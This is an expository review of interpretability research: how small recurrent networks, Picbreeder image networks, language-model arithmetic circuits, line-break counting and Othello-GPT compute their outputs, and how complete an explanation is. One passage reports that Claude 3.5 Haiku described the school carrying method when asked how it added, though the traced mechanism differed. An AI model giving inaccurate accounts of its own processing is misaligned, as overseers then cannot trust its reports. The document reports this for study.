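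These networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values, h:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the next number in the sequence. After reading all n numbers, the network scores each position and outputs the one with the highest score. With d hidden neurons, the three tables of weights have d², d and n × d entries. Accuracy is measured on random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

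ARC studied three of these networks closely and built a more accurate version of each by hand.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The hand-built network finds it with two neurons, A and B. At each step, A becomes ReLU(x + B − A) and B becomes ReLU(A − B − x). If the numbers are 3 and 5, A is 3 after the first step and 2 after the second, while B stays at 0. The first position then scores A − B = 2 and the second scores B − A = −2, so the network correctly picks the first. In general, A − B ends up as the second number minus the first, so the answer is always right.

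The trained network does almost the same thing as the hand-built one. After ARC rescaled its neurons, which doesn't affect the output, all ten weights had the same signs as in the hand-built version. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ only pushes the answer further in the right direction. In the other two, they need to be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the two inputs are nearly equal, at a predicted rate of about one in 13,000 cases (2π × 2,048). The measured error rate is very close to that.

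### When an explanation is complete

People can easily disagree about whether an explanation of a network leaves something out. ARC uses a measure called surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much luck an explanation still requires:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on but leaves unexplained. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given the explanation.

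ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Someone who notices that the last gate is an OR should expect TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, of surprise.

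| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that the two halves of the circuit are exact negations of each other, so the final OR gate always receives one true input and outputs true.

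ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the explanation's total bits with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation. For the ten-weight network, the explanation involves checking ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), which of two coefficients is larger in four regions (4 bits), and two near-equalities to one part in 2,048 (22 bits). ARC thinks the 40-bit total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, so it considers the network fully understood.

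Surprise accounting resembles two-part description length, but it scores explanations of a network instead of hypotheses about data. It does not require the explanation to be simple. If a network has memorised unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, ARC accepts the lookup table as good enough. A network can therefore be fully understood in this sense even if its algorithm is convoluted.

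### Competing with random tests

Checking each region individually works for the ten-weight network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its researchers believe they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. The trained version makes about 150 times as many errors as the hand-built one, so training did not find the best solution.

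Surprise is hard to measure in larger networks, so ARC also uses a more practical test. Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the network's weights. It passes the test if it is at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 checked inputs. Sampling would suggest an average output of 1. Suppose the only available explanation predicts an average of 0. A mechanistic estimate may then include the 100 checked outputs, but it must still use an average of 0 for the remaining inputs until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s.

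Sampling is hard to match. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 random tests give an estimate with a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as those tests has to be about that accurate to match sampling. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered copies of the network. The analysis of the ten-weight network easily met this standard, using a handful of operations to reach a precision that would take tens of thousands of samples. The analysis of the 32-weight network roughly matched sampling.

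ARC conjectures that, for every architecture, a mechanistic procedure can match sampling if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. That explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. Matching sampling would therefore show that the network's behaviour follows from structure an algorithm can use, but not that the structure is simple.

### The readable part of the 432-weight network

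For the network that reads ten numbers, ARC has neither a full explanation nor an estimate that competes with sampling. Its researchers did find five neurons, out of 16, that they could read. After rescaling, these neurons follow approximately these rules, where x is the new number and N2 is the previous value of neuron 2:

- neuron 2 becomes N2 + N4
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − N2 − N4)
- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(N2 − x)
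- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)
- neuron 1 becomes ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

The table follows them through the sequence 3, 1, 5, 4.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it.

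Each of the other three neurons holds a maximum minus the latest number. In the last row the latest number is 4, so adding 4 to each value recovers the maxima. Neuron 7 gives 5, the maximum of the whole sequence. Neuron 6 leaves out the second most recent number and gives 4, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent and gives 5. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, so the second most recent number must be the 5, and the second-largest number is 4.

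ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. Each maximum includes zero as a candidate, so negative numbers don't affect it. Among ten random numbers, fewer than two are positive about 1.1% of the time (11 in 1,024 cases), which may account for most of the network's errors.

The hand-built network is tidier and makes about a fifth as many errors as the trained one, but it has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. In the same architecture, that allows 726 weights instead of 432, although some of these may be zero. This result therefore doesn't show that training missed a tidy solution of the same size, and the trained network is the simpler one if simplicity means using few neurons.

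The rest of the trained network is harder to understand. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. The five rules are also only approximate, and the errors matter more in neurons that depend on several others. ARC says that producing an estimate for this network that matches sampling would be "a major research breakthrough".

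### Later attempts

Readers of the article soon posted partial analyses in the comments. One reader fitted the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% in some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

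A second reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons, and confirmed that neuron 7 compares new inputs with the running maximum. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the network seems to have few redundant neurons. Setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the network's errors come from interference by the other eight numbers.

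Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active at each step when only the two largest numbers are present. Once those are fixed, the network's remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. At most three directions account for roughly 90% or more of the variation in the scores. So the network may be more orderly than its dense weights suggest, although the calculation differs for every pair of positions. These findings come mostly from running the network, and they do not yet give an estimate of its accuracy from the weights alone.

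ARC's later results mostly concern untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. It calls such networks part of the "base case" of a larger programme. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems, again with no learned weights. According to *ARC progress update*, a method for random recurrent networks would be very welcome, so even the untrained counterparts of the AlgZoo networks pose a problem.

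Trained networks also contain structure from gradient descent. In a personal overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers writes that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He adds that good toy examples would be a big win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This makes the 432-weight network a poor basis for claims about trained networks in general.

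### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with simpler solutions that fit them exactly. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture of the whole learned function. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display those values as a picture too.

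The tidy networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users had no fixed target, and they could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

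Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original. The trained network could have represented the tidy solution, since the original weights fit this architecture.

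The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. It has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. The trained network has many more, including irregular fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. Its symmetry appears only at the output.

Varying one weight at a time shows how each network builds its picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, while the rest of the face stays largely intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The same contrast appeared in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. For example, one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem around, while weights that change the apple's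 size in the trained network also change its stem.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, as when separate parts draw the two sides of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent change together. The researchers hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce it, possibly in large models too.

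*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in terms of interventions (deliberate changes to a system). Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently when someone changes a part, which shows that they learned different algorithms.

### How much the pictures prove

The differences between the two skull networks might come from examining neurons one at a time, since a network can store an orderly feature as a combination of neurons that look disorderly individually. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew each layer along its principal components, the combinations of neurons that vary most. The trained skull network looked slightly more organised, but nowhere near as organised as the Picbreeder one. They also changed weights in random combinations instead of one at a time, and the contrast remained. The trained network is therefore unlikely to hide a tidy structure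 that a simple rotation would reveal.

The networks are also unusual because they mix sine waves, bell curves and other activation functions in the same layer. In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks with only ReLU. Skull shapes now appeared inside the networks, but they were covered in irregular fine patterns that cancelled out only at the end. So the disorder does not depend on the mixture of activation functions.

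The small number of examples is a more serious limitation. The paper compares three pictures, and the researchers judge by eye which changes are meaningful. They chose weight changes that show both kinds of network at their best, while trying to keep the selection representative, and published the full set online. They cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found well-separated features in many Picbreeder networks. This supports the claim that the tidy networks are not rare accidents, but it doesn't show how often gradient descent produces untidy ones.

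The two networks also have different histories. Picbreeder's users found a symmetrical pattern between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything looked like a skull, and every later picture in that line inherited it. Gradient descent started from random weights with the finished skull as its target. The networks therefore differ in search algorithm, goal and order of discoveries, and only Picbreeder's was shaped by human taste, which tends to favour symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept this, and suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the algorithm. They cite Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got much larger networks than the originals.

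The experiment shows that the same function can have a tidy and an untidy implementation in one architecture, and that ordinary training found the untidy one. It does not show whether gradient descent usually does so. The training data covered every pixel of one picture and the loss measured only the error, so nothing rewarded the network for reusing its parts. In the modular addition networks, weight decay helped remove memorised answers. Kumar and colleagues agree that suitable regularisation might help, and they suggest training one network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether it learns their shared symmetry.

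A tidy organisation in their sense also differs slightly from a simple one. They point out that the shortest description of the skull might leave out separate controls for the jaw or for winking, because a still picture doesn't need them. Those controls are useful for making new skulls. Drawing the two sides separately, by contrast, is wasteful by any measure of description length.

### Convoluted, unfamiliar or unfinished

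When a researcher can't find a neat algorithm in a network, there are three possible explanations, and each needs different evidence. The failed search alone doesn't show that the network lacks such an algorithm.

The learned algorithm may really be convoluted, with more separate pieces than the task requires, but failing to understand the network is not enough to show this. The evidence for the skull is fairly good because a tidier network exists in the same architecture, and because changing the weights showed that the trained network does not treat the two sides as one pattern.

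The algorithm may instead be compact but unfamiliar, like the Fourier method for modular addition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes another example, a small network that solves mazes with only one path between any two points. Judging by its output, the network seemed to close off dead ends step by step until only the path between start and goal remained. The author read only afterwards that this is a known method called dead-end filling. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from watching the output rather than tracing the weights. But someone who had looked only for a path traced from start to goal might have thought the same behaviour was a mess.

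An algorithm may also seem convoluted simply because the analysis is unfinished, as a dispute over a puzzle set by researcher Stephen Casper illustrates. He published a small transformer and asked others to find the function that had labelled its training data and the mechanism by which the network works. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* explains how the network labels its inputs, but argues that it never learned the original function. *Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* disputes the verdict that the network merely fills in labels from nearby points. It cites regular patterns in the embeddings and interpretable clusters of neurons as signs of a coherent algorithm. Both could be right, because a network can miss the intended function and still compute a different one in an orderly way.

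The analysis of the 432-weight network is still unfinished. Its dense connections could be left over from a clumsy solution, or they could be an efficient way to fit the task into 16 neurons. A hand-built network with 16 neurons and at least 95.3% accuracy would help to decide between these explanations. If it were easy to understand, the small number of neurons could no longer explain why the trained network is hard to understand.

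## Evidence from language models and models of games

Each network discussed so far learned one small task. A language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. It has billions of weights and uses most of them for other things, so tracing how it adds two numbers is much harder. Two teams studied some of the same models and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One found many narrow rules, and the other found a general method based on rotation.

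### Finding the arithmetic circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied four language models: GPT-J (released in 2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B (2024). They gave the models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in a single token. The division problems used whole-number division.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
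|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models look better at division than they are, because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0.

To find the components that matter, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of the computation on one prompt with the same part from another. They ran the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every component. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component with the stored version. The component was either an attention head or an MLP layer, the ordinary hidden layer that follows attention. If it matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. With P for the probabilities before the swap and P* for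 those after it, the effect is

½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

For example, if the swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

In Llama3-8B, the model the researchers analysed most closely, only a few attention heads had a large effect, while most MLP layers contributed. The first MLP layer adds information about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the "=" sign. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal state. These succeeded only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the later MLP layers apparently produce the answer.

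These components form the circuit. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit alone preserves. If q is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, then

faithfulness = (q with the circuit − q with nothing) / (q with the full model − q with nothing)

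where "nothing" means that every component's output is an average. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on average. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 can get fewer than 96% of the answers right. If q is 0.5 with no circuit and 0.98 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.96, but a wrong answer still has the highest score. The researchers also looked for circuits using only prompts that the model answers correctly. That excludes few prompts for Llama3-8B, but Pythia answers only 4% of the subtraction prompts correctly, so its subtraction circuit describes only how it answers those.

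### The rules behind 226 − 68

In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers, and many plots showed clear stripes, blocks or grids. They also checked which numbers each neuron's output weights promote.

Three of the neurons that respond to "226 − 68 =" show how the model gets to 158:

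- One is active when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. It doesn't promote an answer directly, but probably gives later layers information they can use.
- Another is active when the difference is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
- A third is active when the difference ends in 8, and it raises the scores of numbers that end in 8.

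The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers, and only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8. A rule for answers with a middle digit of 5, another type that the researchers found, would leave only 158. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits the most rules. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

They sorted the rules into five types.

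| Type of rule | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|
| Range | A sum between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | A difference divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A difference below 100 that ends in 5 |
| Identical numbers | Subtracting a number from itself, which promotes 0 |
| Several unrelated results | A quotient of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. For a rule that applied to k prompts, the procedure listed the k prompts on which a neuron was most active, or on which it contributed most to the right answer. The neuron matched the rule if this list overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the rule applied to.

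This threshold is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. An unrelated neuron would overlap by about 10% with the rule "the sum ends in 8", because about one sum in ten does, but by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even", because half of all prompts begin with an even number. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the rule types after looking at the plots and set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that their categories depend on human judgement. So the 91% shows that simple descriptions roughly fit most of the neurons, but some neurons may do something else that nobody thought to look for.

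### What happens without the rules

Switching neurons off gives better evidence. For each rule, the researchers switched off all the neurons matched to it and tested the model on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on the other prompts. Accuracy stayed above zero because other rules still supported the right answer, and because some of the switched-off neurons had never responded to all the prompts they should have.

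In a second experiment, the researchers identified which rules applied to a prompt and silenced the neurons that best matched those rules. This caused many more errors than silencing the same number of neurons matched to rules that didn't apply. The effect appeared in all four models and was larger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. This is good evidence for the bag of heuristics, because the researchers could predict from the numbers in a prompt which neurons the model needed to answer it.

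They had less success explaining the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts that the model got wrong, so the mistakes don't seem to come from having too few rules for those prompts. Total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts, so the rules may be too weak or fail to respond when they should. This explanation is tentative because the difference and the sample are both small.

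Nikankin and colleagues traced how the rules develop using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. Silencing the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. They therefore found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in modular addition, where a compact algorithm replaced memorised answers. However, they could not look for an earlier method before step 23,000, because Pythia was not yet good enough at arithmetic.

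### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how models store numbers. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its internal state after the first layer. The state had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the state's position along the direction in which it varied most also changed roughly linearly with the number.

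A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The researchers modelled the internal state for a number a with nine quantities, which are a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as in the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with each angle as a fraction of a full turn.

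| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without whole turns | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

Without noise, the circle with period 100 would be enough on its own to identify a number's last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on every circle.

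To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers again used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the internal state for that number with one built from the helix formula. For comparison, they also tried inserting the real state for the right number, and then only that state's first nine principal components. The figures show how much each replacement raised the correct answer's score at the most effective layer.

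| Task | Real state | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real state and clearly beat the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers. Removing the helix from the internal state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. But the helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, so models probably use other structure for those.

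Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the rest of the computation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the score of the answer.

GPT-J could solve 80% of the prompts with 1% of its MLP neurons, or 4,587. The researchers fitted each neuron's input with a formula made of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

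Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all use the Clock algorithm. They could not isolate the exact operation in step 2, but suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, as in modular addition. The helix for a + b shows how a model stores the sum, but many methods of adding could produce it, including the Pizza algorithm of Zhong and colleagues or a large set of rules. The paper therefore provides strong evidence for the inputs and output of the addition, but weaker evidence for the algorithm that connects them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer than in the other models.

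### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a way to diagram a model's computation on a single prompt. The method trains a "replacement model" whose MLP layers consist of features, components that usually respond to one recognisable pattern. The diagram shows which features influenced each other and the answer.

Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate only has to be within five of the true sum, because the other path supplies the last digit.

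The model gets 5 from 6 and 9 as if looking it up in a table of one-digit sums, which many people also know by heart. But people usually carry the one to the tens column, while the model uses a separate rough estimate. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method with carrying, which didn't match the process they had traced. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

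The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, since volume 0 would have appeared in 1959 and 59 plus 36 is 95. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A narrow rule can therefore be useful in many settings, and a collection of such rules is not necessarily a list of memorised prompts.

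Unlike activation patching, these diagrams rely on a replacement model that only approximates the original, so they can show a step that the original does differently or miss one altogether. Experiments like the one with the journal reduce this risk for the features involved. Each diagram also describes only a single prompt, and the researchers chose which prompts to present.

### Whether the accounts conflict

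Nikankin and colleagues call earlier findings of Fourier features in language models a partial view, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present the bag of heuristics as a competing claim. For addition, much of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that is active whenever a + b ends in 8 follows a rule in the heuristics account and uses the circle with period 10 in the Fourier account. A neuron for sums between 150 and 180 could get its range from the straight line and the circle with period 100. Claude's two paths for addition are split in the same way, with one computing the sum's rough size and the other its exact last digit.

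The helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the rules describe when individual neurons are active. A model could store numbers on a helix and use thousands of neurons, each responding to one part of it, to build the helix for the sum. It is reasonable to call the result an algorithm if one short formula describes how all these neurons work together, but "bag of heuristics" is more accurate if each neuron needs its own description. The fitted formulas in GPT-J preserved about three-quarters of the performance, but each neuron had its own constants, so this doesn't settle the question.

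For multiplication and division, the evidence favours a looser collection of rules. The helix explains those tasks less well, and Llama3-8B has neurons that respond to patterns the four periods don't cover. One of its multiplication neurons, for example, responds to multiples of 13.

The two papers also tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without instructions, and it got 23% right. GPT-J also seems to store three-digit numbers differently, because the straight line in its internal state breaks off sharply at 100. The model may therefore use a fairly regular method for small numbers and a less regular one for larger numbers.

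These language models all appeared between 2021 and 2024, and it is unclear whether models released in 2026 add the same way. How a model splits numbers into tokens could matter as much as its age. Gemma-2-9B tokenizes each digit separately, so it must at least combine the digits first. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that tokenize digits separately, because people's standard methods of arithmetic depend on separating the digits.

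### Counting the characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a clearer case of one mechanism with two descriptions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose the lines are 60 characters wide, the current line has 52, and the next word has ten letters. The model should start a new line, but its input is a sequence of tokens of varying length, with no visual layout. It has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

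Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and stores the total as a position on a curve. The curve lies in only a few of the many dimensions of the internal state. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which lets the model estimate the distance to the end of the line.

The same count also appears as a family of features, each active over a certain range of positions. The researchers compare them to place cells, nerve cells that respond when an animal is in a particular place. Examining these features one at a time would give a list of narrow rules, such as "the line has about 40 characters so far". The whole family can be described much more briefly as one curve and a few simple operations on it, and this description also shows how the rules fit together.

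This shows why counting narrow features can make an algorithm seem more complicated than it is, though it doesn't prove that the rules for arithmetic also combine into a simple algorithm. The study also covered only one model and one task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an online report that hasn't been peer-reviewed, tested openly available models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they place line breaks. It also reports cases where automatically generated descriptions of features were wrong.

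### Othello: a readable board and many local rules

Games make this kind of analysis easier because researchers know the exact rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then become the player's.

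Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal Othello moves. It receives only a list of moves such as "C3, C4, D5" and predicts which moves are legal next. Its top prediction is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. A linear classifier can tell from the internal state at layer 6 whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. When researchers edit the internal state to represent a different position, the predicted moves change to match. The network therefore keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict moves.

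The board state can be read from OthelloGPT's activations, but that doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, found that the network uses many local rules. One is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. Across many games, the network's estimate of who owned a square often fluctuated from layer to layer, as one would expect if it was adding up unreliable clues.

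The step from the board to the legal moves was also local. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal. Using 60,000 board positions, the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% under a looser standard that also allowed neurons for several moves.

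Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by about 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. The researchers suggest that this suppression helps the network give all legal moves the same probability. The small effects in the middle layers may mean that several neurons contribute to each move's probability, but they also make it harder to confirm what each neuron does. The researchers say they can't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

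A long list of patterns can have a short description. In a line of n squares, there are (n − 1)(n − 2) ways to choose a move and one of the player's own pieces with at least one square between them. The rows contribute 336 patterns, the columns 336 and the diagonals 364, for a total of 1,036. A few lines of code could generate them all. A reader commenting on the report made a similar point about circuits that add numbers. Even a standard method looks like a mass of unrelated local checks if all the steps happen in parallel.

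Othello-GPT's architecture may keep it from learning a simpler algorithm. An Othello game can last 60 moves, and the obvious method updates the board after each one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't feed the finished board from one move back into the early layers for the next. In the comments on the report, one reader doubted for this reason that a network of this shape could implement a simpler solution, and someone replied that the bag of heuristics is plausibly close to the best available. Another reader suggested that a narrower network, trained on a smaller but more varied set of games, might learn a more compact algorithm. As with the 432-weight network that ARC studied, nobody has built a simpler network of the same size for comparison. Even so, Othello-GPT occasionally makes mistakes that a short Othello program would not.

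Networks for other games may do more than apply local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state, and found that in some positions such representations of future moves are crucial to its choice of move. They established this look-ahead only for certain kinds of position, and the network could use simpler rules elsewhere.

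### Maps and orbits

All the evidence in this section so far comes from studying the networks' internals. Researchers can also test whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single simple picture of the world. These tests examine the learned function, so they work whatever algorithm the network uses.

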